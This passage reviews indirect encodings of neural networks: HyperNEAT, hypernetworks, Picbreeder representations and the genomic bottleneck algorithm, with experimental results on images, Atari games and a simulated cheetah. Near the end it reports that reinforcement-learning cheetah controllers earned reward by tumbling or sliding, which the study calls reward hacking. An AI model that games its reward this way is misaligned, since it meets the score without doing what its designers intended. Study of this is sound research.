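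In the simplest problem, evolution had to reproduce a given list of 81 weights. In the fully regular version, all 81 had the same value. In the other versions, Clune and colleagues replaced between 10 and 100 percent of the weights with random numbers. The direct encoding did equally well on every version because it treats each weight separately. HyperNEAT was ahead early on whenever at least 60 percent of the weights were identical, but after 1,000 generations it beat the direct encoding only on the fully regular list. The two did equally well when 10 percent of the weights were random, and the direct encoding did better when more were.

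The second problem used two grids of 7 × 7 neurons. Each input had to pass its value to one particular output and to no other, so nearly all of the 2,401 possible connections had to be zero. HyperNEAT solved the most regular version perfectly in eight of ten runs, and its scores fell as Clune and colleagues scattered the targets over different columns and rows. It beat the direct encoding on every version, because even with scattered targets the network has to repeat "one connection on, the rest off" 49 times. On smaller grids the pattern repeats fewer times, and the direct encoding caught up with HyperNEAT and overtook it.

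The third problem was to make a simulated four-legged robot run as far as possible in six seconds. A network with three layers of 20 neurons and 800 connections controlled its 12 joints. The legs are alike, so a good controller can use the same wiring for each. To make the problem less regular, Clune and colleagues made some joints faulty by adding a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees to every angle the network output for them. They ran each method 50 times at each number of faulty joints.

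When the robots had no faults, every controller that HyperNEAT produced had a coordinated gait. Most of these robots bounded with all four legs in step, and some moved three legs together and the fourth in opposition, rather like a gallop. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped and eventually fell. On average, only the HyperNEAT gaits lasted longer than the six seconds used to test them during evolution.

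Some of this advantage existed before selection began. A few of the random CPPNs in the first generation already moved the legs together, roughly as if walking, while none of the random direct genomes did. Among HyperNEAT offspring produced by mutation alone, 5.8 percent improved on their parent's score more than twentyfold, compared with 0.35 and 0.21 percent for the two direct encodings. Large drops in score were also more common, but selection discards those offspring.

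Some of the best CPPNs had as few as 9 nodes and 26 connections, a compression ratio of about 31 to 1 if only connections are counted. The genomes tended to be larger on less regular problems, most clearly in the two-grid task, where the correlation between irregularity and the number of CPPN nodes was 0.91.

These small genomes depended on the layout that the experimenters supplied, which contained knowledge of the body, as it had for the simulated octopus arm. The default layout placed the two left legs next to each other, and likewise the two right legs. Clune and colleagues also ran evolution with the legs in three other orders. All four gaits in which the left legs moved together against the right legs came from the default order. All seven gaits in which the front legs moved together against the back legs came from orders that placed the two front legs next to each other in the layout.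 In earlier experiments with the same robot and task, HyperNEAT performed worse and needed larger genomes when they put the neurons at random coordinates.

### Making exceptions

The list of 81 weights shows most clearly why HyperNEAT does worse on irregular problems. When 90 percent of the weights were identical, HyperNEAT set all 81 to the common value within a few generations, then ran for hundreds of generations without finding the exceptions. A CPPN computes every weight with the same function, so a mutation that corrects one weight usually changes many others that were already right. To alter a single connection, the function must have a narrow bump at one point in four-dimensional space and almost no change anywhere else. That takes extra nodes with finely adjusted weights, and each unrelated exception requires its own bump. HyperNEAT can vary a pattern, but the variations that Clune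 and colleagues saw were mostly regular themselves and affected whole regions.

A harder problem might also lower the scores under any encoding. To separate the two explanations, Clune and colleagues tested a hybrid method, HybrID. It starts with HyperNEAT, then at a chosen generation converts each generated network into a direct genome, so that evolution continues on the individual weights. If the scores fell only because the problem was harder, the switch should not help much.

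| Faulty joints, out of 12 | HyperNEAT compared with direct encoding | Gain of HybrID over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | better than both versions | 5%, not significant |
| 1 | better than both versions | 10%, not significant |
| 4 | no clear lead over both | 27% |
| 8 | worse than the fixed-network version | 64% |
| 12 | worse than ordinary NEAT | 44% |

HybrID also beat both direct encodings at every number of faulty joints, so the regular pattern was a better starting point than random weights even when every joint was faulty. The second phase usually left the overall pattern in place. In one network, the only visible change was one strong new connection.

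The switch improves performance, but the genome then lists all 800 weights and is no longer compressed. An animal's genome could not grow like this to hold exceptions for each synapse. But Clune and colleagues point out that learning could supply the exceptions instead. The animal would inherit a roughly correct pattern, and experience would adjust single connections. The genome would then have to specify only the regular part of a skill.

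### Placing neurons and choosing their functions

In standard HyperNEAT, the experimenter decides where the neurons go. ES-HyperNEAT, which Risi and Stanley introduced in 2012, uses the CPPN's own pattern to decide. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes how the program divides the space into four squares, divides those again, and places neurons where the CPPN's output varies a lot from point to point. Where the output is nearly constant, extra neurons would have about the same connections and add little. A newer version, EMR-HyperNEAT, evaluates all the candidate positions at once and then filters them, which suits graphics processors.

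Researchers have added inputs and outputs to the CPPN so that it determines other properties of the network. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) describes HyperNEAT-LEO, in which a separate output determines whether a connection exists, with a bias toward modular networks. *Using Indirect Encoding of Multiple Brains to Produce Multimodal Behavior* (2016) describes a method that adds an input for the agent's situation, so that one genome generates a different network for each situation. The networks can share any features that don't depend on that input.

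HyperNEAT normally applies the same activation function to the weighted sum of inputs at every neuron in the large network, often tanh, an S-shaped curve that only rises. In *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added a CPPN output that picks one of 18 functions for each neuron based on its position. They also tested the functions one at a time on a parity problem, in which the network has to report whether an odd number of its inputs are on.

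A single hidden neuron with a cosine activation can compute parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, for any number of inputs. If k inputs are on, it outputs cos(πk), which is +1 when k is even and −1 when k is odd. If each neuron can only switch on as its input rises, several neurons are needed. One switches on when at least one input is on, the next when at least two are, and so on, and the output neuron alternately adds and subtracts their signals. With three inputs on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which indicates an odd number.

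All 30 evolutionary runs with sine neurons solved four-input parity, in about three generations on average, while none of the 30 runs with tanh neurons solved it in 300 generations. Neither a larger population nor 260 times as many possible neuron positions helped. The failed tanh networks typically had ten hidden neurons, and the solution needs only four, so evolution had a suitable network available but did not find the alternating weights.

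Sine neurons had an advantage only with this search method and this kind of problem. When Claret and colleagues used gradient descent on a fixed, wider layer, the ranking reversed, and tanh networks reliably solved parity with up to eight inputs. Evolution was equally successful at approximating a sine curve with all 18 functions. A search method may therefore never reach a solution that the encoding can express, even if another method finds it easily.

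### Training the generator by gradient descent

Nothing in the idea of a weight generator requires evolution. If the generator is itself a smooth function of its parameters, gradient descent can train it. As in ordinary training, the program calculates how the error depends on each of the large network's weights. The chain rule then passes this information back to each parameter θ of the generator:

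∂E/∂θ = Σ (∂E/∂w) × (∂w/∂θ), summed over all the generated weights w

Training changes only the generator's parameters. If a parameter affects many weights, its gradient is the sum of the contributions through each of them, so it moves in the direction in which its combined effect on those weights reduces the loss.

In *Convolution by Evolution*, Fernando and colleagues (2016) evolved the structure of CPPNs, trained their weights by gradient descent, and let offspring inherit the trained values. A CPPN with about 200 parameters generated 157,684 weights for a network that removes noise from images. That network's results were comparable to those of a fully connected network more than a hundred times larger than the CPPN.

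Ha, Dai and Le (2016) dropped evolution in *HyperNetworks*, whose title became the general name for networks that generate the weights of other networks. They compared the generator to a genotype and the network it generates to a phenotype. For image recognition, the generator received a short list of numbers for each layer of the large network and produced that layer's weights. These lists replace HyperNEAT's coordinates, but they are learned with the generator rather than chosen in advance, so they count toward the genome's size.

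In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, 4,240 parameters generated a layer of 12,544 weights with almost no loss of accuracy. In a much deeper network for recognizing objects in photographs, a realistic task at the time, the generator and its lists had about 148,000 parameters, roughly a fifteenth of the 2.2 million in the same architecture trained directly. The error rate rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent. Ha, Dai and Le also built a second type of generator for text, which changes the weights at every step of a sequence. This type is a poor model of a genome because its output depends on the network's current input.

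### The same picture from two kinds of search

If evolution and gradient descent can both train a weight generator, it matters whether they produce the same kind. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared CPPNs that draw the same picture but come from different searches. Pictures make the comparison easy because one image shows everything a CPPN does, and an image for each internal neuron shows what that neuron contributes.

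The evolved CPPNs came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 images, a visitor picked one or more as parents, and NEAT mutated the CPPNs behind them to make the next 15. Visitors could publish images they liked, and others could continue breeding from those. Nobody set an overall goal. Most possible CPPNs draw shapeless blobs, but Picbreeder's visitors found thousands of recognizable images, including the skull, butterfly and apple that Kumar and colleagues studied.

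Kumar and colleagues then trained new networks by gradient descent to copy these images pixel by pixel. The irregular networks that NEAT had evolved were unsuitable for this. In all three attempts at the skull, training got stuck before reproducing the image. So they converted each evolved CPPN into a standard layered network that performs the same calculation, which guaranteed that training could have reached the evolved solution. They gave this layout new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps. The resulting copies were practically identical to the originals.

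The two networks were very different internally. In the network that evolved to draw the skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, the two halves do not become symmetric until the final output, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of fine patterns that hardly resemble a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces and that features that ought to be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

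The difference also appears when a single weight changes. In the evolved skull, varying one weight opens the mouth wider, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, varying one weight swings only the stem. In the copies, similar changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they printed, but they also released the complete set.

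All these networks map coordinates to colors with the same kinds of functions, so whether a CPPN genome is orderly also depends on the search that produced it. Kumar and colleagues explain the result by the order in which features were discovered. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry arose between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent optimized for the finished image from the start, and nothing in that process favored establishing symmetry first.

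A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the difference is not simply between evolution and gradient descent. They used NEAT to evolve CPPNs to match fixed target images from Picbreeder, without human selection. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. Because the encoding and algorithm were the same, the fixed target is the most likely cause. But the evidence is indirect, because a larger network is not necessarily more disorganized.

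Kumar and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to look for order in combinations of the copies' neurons, and found only slightly more than in single neurons. When they varied the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one describes the neurons, the copies' images still became incoherent while the evolved skull stayed coherent. Copies built from conventional neurons had the same disorder, so the unusual mix of functions did not cause it.

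Other doubts remain. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated offspring, so they favored lineages in which small changes gave appealing new pictures. The test with single weights measures almost the same property, but the copies' training did not reward it. The copies could also use every connection in a dense layout, while the originals grew from small, sparse networks. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether penalizing unnecessary connections would bring the two closer. Finally, each copy learned only one image. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might represent their symmetry once because that would be more efficient. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open.

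Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same disorder. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but they argue that a model can give correct answers everywhere and still be disorganized inside, as the copied skull is, so better answers cannot settle the question. Studies of networks' internal workings are more informative. In one they cite, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules for particular positions instead of the general rules of the game. That is an example of fracture, but it does not show how common fracture is or whether different training would have avoided it.

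Later work has begun to test whether the internal difference matters in practice. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that orderly Picbreeder CPPNs forget less than others when they learn something new. This means that two genomes can specify identical behavior at birth and still differ in how well later mutation or learning can build on it.

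## The genomic bottleneck algorithm and the skill it installs

The genomic bottleneck algorithm, like HyperNEAT, uses a small network to compute every weight of a large one. Shuvaev and colleagues first described it in a 2021 preprint and published the final version in 2024. The small network is called the genomic network, or g-network. The large network, which performs the task, is called the phenotype network, or p-network. The g-network receives binary labels for two neurons, rather than their coordinates as in HyperNEAT, and gradient descent trains both networks. The goal is a g-network that produces a p-network with high innate performance, meaning that the p-network does well before any training of its own.

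Biologists can occasionally run a similar test on animals. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that blocked all neural activity in developing fish. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw, so they had not needed practice to wire the circuits for these behaviors.

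### From labels to weights

The first task was MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The p-network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 hidden neurons and 10 outputs (one for each digit). Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 635,200 weights. Each hidden and output neuron also has a bias, a constant it adds to its weighted sum. With these 810 biases, the p-network has 636,010 parameters.

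Every neuron has a label of ten binary digits. A pixel's label gives its column in five digits and its row in the other five, using a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. For example, 3 and 4 are 00010 and 00110 in a Gray code, but 00011 and 00100 in ordinary binary, which differ in three digits. Neighboring pixels therefore have similar labels, which makes it easier for the g-network to find rules that depend on position. The hidden neurons are numbered from 1 to 800 in ordinary binary, and each output neuron's label has a single 1, in a different position for each neuron.

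To generate the weight from the pixel in column 3 and row 4 to hidden neuron 5, the program joins their labels into 00010 00110 0000000101. The g-network passes these 20 digits through a layer of 30 neurons and a layer of 10, and its one output is the weight. The program repeats this for all 627,200 pairs of a pixel and a hidden neuron. A second g-network generates the 8,000 weights between the hidden and output neurons, and a third, smaller one generates each hidden neuron's bias from that neuron's label.

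In the biological interpretation, each digit represents whether a neuron carries a certain molecular marker, and the g-network uses two neurons' markers to determine how strongly they connect. One digit could, for example, separate neurons that excite others from neurons that inhibit them. Shuvaev and colleagues do not intend the g-network as a realistic model of development, which involves many steps between a gene and a synapse.

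The genome consists of everything needed to run these three networks, plus the ten output biases. It stores those biases directly, because a network to generate them would have more than ten parameters.

| Part of the genome | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-network for the first layer of connections (20-30-10-1) | 20 × 30 + 30 × 10 + 10 = 910 | 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 | 951 |
| g-network for the second layer of connections (20-30-10-1) | 910 | 41 | 951 |
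| Network for the hidden neurons' biases (10-5-1) | 10 × 5 + 5 = 55 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 61 |
| Output biases, stored directly | | | 10 |
| Total | | | 1,973 |

Dividing 636,010 by 1,973 gives a compression ratio of 322. The smallest version of the genome uses hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons in the two main g-networks. It has 613 parameters, for a ratio of 1,038.

### The training cycle

Shuvaev and colleagues want a genome G that is small and whose p-network makes few errors at birth. They write the two goals as one quantity to minimize:

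J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here E₀ is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how much weight genome size gets relative to error. In practice, the researchers choose the size of the g-networks in advance and then make the error as small as they can, rather than minimizing this sum directly.

The obvious way to reduce the error is to pass it back through the p-network into the g-network, as in other weight generators. In a 2022 version of their preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues explain that they found this inefficient, because the program has to regenerate every weight for each small batch of images. They used a cycle of separate steps instead. For MNIST, it works as follows:

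1. Train the p-network on 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set. In the first cycle it starts from random weights.
2. Train the g-networks to reproduce the p-network's new weights. The inputs are pairs of labels, the correct answers are the corresponding weights, and a sample of about a sixth of the weights is enough for one cycle.
3. Use the g-networks to generate a complete new set of weights, and put these into the p-network.
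4. Return to the first step, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

After the last cycle, the g-networks generate the p-network once more. The innate performance of this p-network is its accuracy on images not used to train either type of network.

A small example shows why alternating between the networks works better than compressing a finished one. Suppose a network has two weights and performs perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 6, and its genome is a single number that sets both weights. Ordinary training might end at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1. The genome comes closest to these values by setting both weights to 2.5, which makes w₁ + 2w₂ equal 7.5 instead of 6. Gradient descent from there moves the weights to 2.2 and 1.9. The genome then sets both to 2.05, and the sum is 6.15. One more cycle brings it to 6.015. The weights are approaching w₁ = w₂ = 2, the only perfect solution this genome can express.

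The cycle also keeps the g-network from wasting capacity on weights that do not matter. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images are almost always blank, so training hardly changes the weights attached to them. The g-network generated those weights, so it has almost nothing to correct. If it had to copy a network trained from random weights, it would also have to reproduce the random values left in those weights.

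"Innate" here means only that the last p-network had no training. Producing the genome took 5 million presentations of labeled images, or about 83 passes through the training set. Ordinary training from random weights reaches its best accuracy in about 20 passes. Each cycle also writes what the p-network has learned into the genome, which animals cannot do.

torchGB, a later open-source implementation, returns to the direct method. It regenerates the weights for every batch and passes the error back into the g-networks, dividing the work among several processors. It also works with transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

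### Starting a deeper network

The cycle needed a change for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, including airplanes, cats and cars. The p-network is a convolutional network with nine layers and 1,369,738 parameters. Each layer has one g-network for its weights and another for its biases, 18 in all. A weight's 20-digit label gives its position in a small filter and the filter's input and output channels. The convolutional design already reuses each filter across the image, before the g-networks compress them.

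Untrained g-networks generate poor weights, and in a deep network the resulting errors grow from layer to layer. The p-networks they generated for CIFAR-10 produced only zeros, which left gradient descent with no indication of which way to change the weights. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore phased the g-networks in gradually. At the start of cycle n, they set the p-network's weights to a mixture:

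Wₙ = ε(n) × Wₙ₋₁ + [1 − ε(n)] × W̃ₙ₋₁, with ε(n) = exp(−n/20)

Here Wₙ₋₁ is the p-network's weights after training in the previous cycle, and W̃ₙ₋₁ is the g-networks' approximation of them. In the first cycle, 95 percent of the mixture comes directly from the trained weights. The two shares are about equal by cycle 14, and by cycle 100 the direct share is under 1 percent. At cycle 500 it is practically zero, so the final network gets its weights from the genome alone.

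In each CIFAR-10 cycle, the p-network trained for ten passes through the training images. Most of the weight g-networks then trained for two passes through the weights, while those for the first and last layers trained for twelve. Over 500 cycles, the p-network made 5,000 passes through the images.

### Performance before training

A network that guesses at random gets 10 percent right on either task. The generated networks did far better:

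| Task | Parameters in the genome | Compression ratio | Innate accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,973 | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,353 | 470 | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 613 | 1,038 | about 80% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92 | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,378 | 146 | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361 | 56% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues describe 94 percent accuracy on MNIST as almost equal to full training, although it means three times as many errors. The CIFAR-10 photographs were harder to compress. At similar compression ratios of 322 and 361, the digit network lost 4 percentage points of accuracy and the photograph network lost 33. Shuvaev and colleagues also report excellent compression on two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K and Caltech-256, as evidence that the method scales up. The article's main text gives no accuracies for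 these, so CIFAR-10 is the harder image test with reported figures.

The skill depended on which neurons the weights connected, not only on the weights' values. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights from the 322-fold MNIST genome, keeping the same values but moving them to different connections, the network's accuracy fell to 10 percent. The values still helped with learning, since the shuffled network learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights.

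The compressed network also had different patterns of pixel weights. Shuvaev and colleagues summarized these patterns with multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that similar ones lie close together. For the same accuracy, the compressed network's map needed fewer dimensions. Its main patterns resembled small patches of stripes, which respond to edges, while those of the ordinary network looked more like templates for particular digits. This comparison of patterns is visual, but it fits the idea that a small genome favors parts that a network can reuse.

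High compression on MNIST is weak evidence for the power of wiring rules, though, because other encodings also need few numbers for this task. When Li and colleagues trained a fully connected digit network only along random directions in weight space, 750 numbers were enough to reach 90 percent of its usual performance. The g-networks reached about 80 percent accuracy with 613 parameters and 91 percent with 1,353, so they used their parameters about as efficiently as a method that relies on no regularity in the weights. But the g-network's decoder is much simpler than the huge table of random numbers that method uses to produce weights.

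Lachi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later repeated the image experiments over a wide range of compression ratios and compared the original method with one that draws weights at random. In the newer method, the genome sorts neurons into types and stores an average weight and a spread for each pair of types. Development then draws each weight from the matching distribution. Innate accuracy fell steadily with compression under both methods. The original did better at low compression, and the random version did better at high compression on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. So the original method's losses at high compression come partly from how it encodes weights, since another genome of the same size can specify a better network.

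To illustrate why evolution would favor innate skill, Shuvaev and colleagues simulated organisms whose survival depended on recognizing digits. An organism's probability p of still being alive changes at each step according to its accuracy c:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

The constant α sets how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, a newborn with 94 percent accuracy has a 0.6 percent chance of dying in the first step, and one that guesses at random has a 9 percent chance. Over several dozen generations, the organisms with innate skill completely replaced those that had to learn everything. That result follows almost directly from the assumption that mistakes are as dangerous for a newborn as for an adult. But parents can protect their young from many mistakes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

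### Video games

The compression ratios were much higher for two Atari games. In one of them, BeamRider, the player shoots down enemy ships while avoiding debris. The p-network had about 3.3 million parameters, took screen images as input and chose among nine actions. Shuvaev and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, using the game's score as the reward, and compressed each layer with its own g-network.

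At a compression ratio of 492, the generated network played its first game at nearly the level it would reach with training. Average scores over the first five games remained high at ratios up to about 3,500, where the genome had fewer than a thousand parameters. The highest ratio tested was 4,120. Results were similar in Space Invaders, where the ratios ranged from 496 to 2,855. The method also produced a controller for a simulated running cheetah, but the ratio that Shuvaev and colleagues highlight for it is only 4.9.

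These games are an easier test than the ratios suggest. In BeamRider, a network with random weights scored about half as much as it did after several hundred games of training, whereas on MNIST an untrained network got 10 percent of the answers right and a trained one got 98 percent. Some Atari games also take very little information to play, as Such and colleagues had found with a Frostbite player specified by a single seed.

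### How the genome grows with the network

Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their genome can stay small no matter how large the p-network becomes. Distinguishing N neurons takes labels of log₂ N binary digits, so doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. The g-network then needs two more inputs, which add 60 weights with 30 neurons in its first hidden layer.

A g-network with the MNIST design has 951 parameters and accepts ten-digit binary labels, enough for 1,024 neurons. The 10¹⁰ neurons of the human cortex would need 34-digit labels. A g-network that accepts labels of that length would have 2,391 parameters and could output a weight for each of the 10²⁰ possible connections.

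They contrast this with hypernetworks, the weight generators of Ha, Dai and Le. They say a hypernetwork reduces an N × N table of weights to one of lower rank, in which D numbers for each neuron determine all its connections, so the genome has to hold about N × D numbers. With D = 10, a network the size of the cortex would need 10¹¹ numbers, far more than 2,391.

The logarithm describes how large a g-network must be to tell the neurons apart, but it must be larger to wire them usefully. A given task may require wiring that 2,391 parameters cannot specify. The image experiments suggest that the task matters more than the number of neurons. The CIFAR-10 network had about twice as many parameters as the MNIST network, and its weight g-networks also received 20 digits. Yet its largest genome was more than seven times the size of the largest MNIST genome, and its innate accuracy was still lower.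 A direct test of the claim would make the p-network much larger, keep the task the same, and check whether a genome that grows only with log N preserves performance.

The comparison with hypernetworks also depends on what counts as part of the genome. The count includes the numbers a hypernetwork learns for each neuron but excludes the g-network's neuron labels. Arbitrary labels for 10¹⁰ neurons would take 3.4 × 10¹¹ bits, more than fifty times the capacity of the human genome. Orderly labels would take far fewer bits, but a hypernetwork could use them too and save the same space.

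Free labels help more with some neurons than with others. The hidden neurons in the MNIST network are interchangeable before training, so it doesn't matter which one is number 5, and training can give that neuron whatever role suits its label. But a pixel's role depends on its position in the image, so its label has to match that position. The Gray code therefore gives the g-network information about which pixels are neighbors, which an animal's development would have to provide in some other way.

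Using a separate genome for each layer weakens the claim further. If every layer needs its own g-network, the total genome size grows in proportion to the number of layers, even if each g-network grows only with log N. An animal has one genome for its whole brain. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest later using a single g-network for all layers. A few more digits in each label could identify the layer, but the g-network would also need enough capacity to represent the differences between layers.

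### Pruning and the compression of real brains

Engineers more often shrink a network by pruning, which removes the connections that contribute least. Shuvaev and colleagues cite work in which pruning removed 90 percent of a network's weights, a tenfold reduction, with minimal loss of accuracy. The g-networks achieved much greater compression, 322-fold and 92-fold, but lost 4 and 13 percentage points of accuracy, respectively. Ha, Dai and Le's generator falls in between, with about 15-fold compression and a loss of 1.5 points on photographs.

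A description of a pruned network also has to record which connections remain. The cortex is already sparse, yet Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of its connections would fill about 260 terabytes. Pruning alone therefore cannot shrink the description of its wiring enough to fit in a genome.

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a news article about the study, gives a similar figure of 280 terabytes for the cortex. In it, Alexei Koulakov, one of the study's two senior researchers, compares this to 32 years of high-definition video, and the genome to about one hour. He says the necessary compression is 400,000-fold and that technology cannot yet match it. The highest ratio at which BeamRider performance held up is about a hundredth of that figure.

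But 400,000-fold compression would not by itself show that a model had matched biology. A g-network with 2,391 parameters for 10¹⁰ neurons would have a ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁶ and might do nothing useful. The laboratory's figure also covers the exact wiring of one cortex, which is more than a genome has to specify. The genome's absolute size matters at least as much as the ratio. At 32 bits per parameter, the largest CIFAR-10 genome holds about 480,000 bits, and the human genome can hold over ten thousand times as many. Even if only a small part of that capacity is available for wiring the brain, it allows far more elaborate rules than any in these experiments.

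### What the genome specified

In all these experiments, the genome specified competence at a task that the experimenters had chosen and scored. In the image tasks, people had labeled the images, and the p-network learned from those labels in every cycle. The MNIST genome encodes a general way of recognizing digits, which also works on images outside the training set. Even the largest one is too small to hold a copy of the labels. At 32 bits per parameter, its 1,973 parameters hold about 63,000 bits, while the labels of the 60,000 training images would take about 199,000.

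The BeamRider genome specified something closer to behavior. For each of the nine actions, the p-network estimates how many points will follow by adding a value for the current situation to an advantage for the action. A newly generated network already has these estimates, so it can play without receiving any reward. The scoring rule is in the game's software, outside both the genome and the p-network. If a programmer changed the rule to subtract points for hitting an enemy ship, a newly generated network would still shoot at the ships. Training could correct this, but only with rewards from the changed game. An animal has no outside program to score its actions, so for it to learn from rewards after birth, its genome must also help specify what its brain treats as rewarding.

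## What compression does to generalization and later learning

A network that performs well at birth may still generalize poorly, meaning that its skill does not carry over to conditions that played no part in producing the genome. It may also learn no faster than a network with random weights, as measured by improvement per round of practice. A genome could provide innate performance, generalization or faster learning without the other two.

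A network whose genome gives it a head start can reach a target accuracy sooner without learning faster. Suppose a randomly initialized network needs ten rounds of training to reach 70 percent accuracy and another ten to reach 85 percent. A network that starts at 70 percent and learns at the same rate reaches 85 percent after ten rounds instead of twenty. To test whether a network with a head start also learns faster, researchers can shift its learning curve to the right until its starting point lies on the random network's curve. If the curves then coincide, the genome supplied only a head start.

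Shuvaev and colleagues expected a small genome to help with generalization as well as innate skill. A g-network with too few parameters to copy every weight has to use patterns that many weights share. They hoped these patterns would reflect general features of the world, such as edges in images, rather than accidents of the training examples. The bottleneck would then act as a regularizer, a constraint meant to improve generalization by steering learning toward simpler solutions. But training a genome on one task favors any pattern that helps with that task, and even a simple pattern may not help with others.

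They also draw a parallel with the information bottleneck, an older idea about compressing a network's internal activity rather than its weights. Its supporters proposed that networks generalize well because their inner layers discard most of the information in the input. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) measured how much information trained networks kept and compared it with their accuracy on new examples. Networks that kept less were more accurate with some combinations of architecture and dataset, and less accurate with others. Compression of this kind does not reliably improve generalization, so it provides no general rule for predicting what a small genome will do.

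### Transfer between image collections

Shuvaev and colleagues first tested further training on the same task. They took the networks that their genomes had generated for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and trained them on those photographs in the ordinary way. To their surprise, compression did not affect learning speed. Once they shifted the learning curves to line them up, the generated networks at all three compression ratios improved at the same rate as a network that had started from random weights.

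Shuvaev and colleagues then tested transfer to new tasks, including Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but contains ten kinds of clothing instead of handwritten digits. A network generated from the 322-fold compressed MNIST genome learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than a random network, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspect that both datasets are so simple that a network can solve either one without learning anything about images in general, so the MNIST genome contained nothing useful for the new task.

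Transfer worked better from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues carried over some or all of the nine layers of a CIFAR-10 network, gave the rest random weights, and trained the whole network on house numbers. They either copied the transferred weights from an ordinary trained network or generated them from the compressed genome.

| Layers carried over from CIFAR-10 | Learning on house numbers |
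|---|---|
| None | about 20 passes through the training images |
| All nine, copied | about 1 pass |
| All nine, generated from the genome | no different from copying |
| First layer only, copied | 50% accuracy after 4.8 passes |
| First layer only, generated from the genome | 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes |
| Last two layers, generated from the genome | slower than with random weights |

When all nine layers were transferred, weights generated from the genome worked as well as copied weights. Compression therefore lost nothing that mattered for the new task, even though the genome had roughly a hundredth as many parameters. The evidence that compression helped comes from transferring only the first layer, where the network with generated weights reached 50 percent accuracy in two-thirds of the time needed with copied weights. The other eight layers were random in both networks, so neither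 could have started with much skill, and the difference probably reflects faster learning. Generated weights also did better than copied ones when the first two layers were transferred.

The genome's advantage therefore depended on which part of the network it specified. The early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges, which appear in both house numbers and photographs of cats. The last layers combine features into the categories of one task. Shuvaev and colleagues point out a similar division in animals, whose early visual systems are similar across species while later stages are more specialized.

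It is less clear that the regularity of the weights caused the faster learning. In an ordinary network, the first layer adapts during training to the particular layers above it, and random replacements break that fit. Weights from a g-network may depend less on it. The comparison also does not show that a genome is better than a conventional regularizer, such as a penalty on large weights. The experiment with house numbers used richer images, a deeper network and a convolutional design, any of which could explain why it succeeded when the one with clothing failed.

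### The running cheetah

The most striking claim that the bottleneck acts as a regularizer comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal that moves in a vertical plane. Its controller receives 17 numbers describing the body's positions, angles and velocities, and sets the torque at six joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with the force used. The p-network has 6,092 parameters, so 4.9-fold compression leaves about 1,240 in the genome.

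With random weights, the cheetah flails in place. After several thousand episodes of ordinary training, some controllers ran normally, but Shuvaev and colleagues report that most made the cheetah tumble along on its head or slide on its back, often earning about as much reward as a normal runner. They call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The controllers that came from a compressed genome moved normally from the first episode, at close to the speed that training would eventually reach, and none seemed to tumble or slide.

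Shuvaev and colleagues then made gravity 50 percent stronger to simulate the weight an animal gains as it grows. The compressed controllers did poorly at first but recovered within several hundred episodes. Uncompressed controllers, already fully trained under normal gravity, recovered much more slowly. The proposed explanation is that sliding and tumbling do not work well in a heavier body, so the uncompressed controllers had to unlearn these movements before learning to run.

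These results are suggestive, but the evidence is thin. The compression is mild compared with the 92-fold and 322-fold ratios in the image experiments, and the learning curves come from four training runs. Shuvaev and colleagues identified the gaits by watching sample episodes and do not report a measurement such as the share of time the cheetah spent on its back. "Reward hacking" also overstates the difference, because the reward was only for speed at low effort, which the cheetah achieved by sliding.

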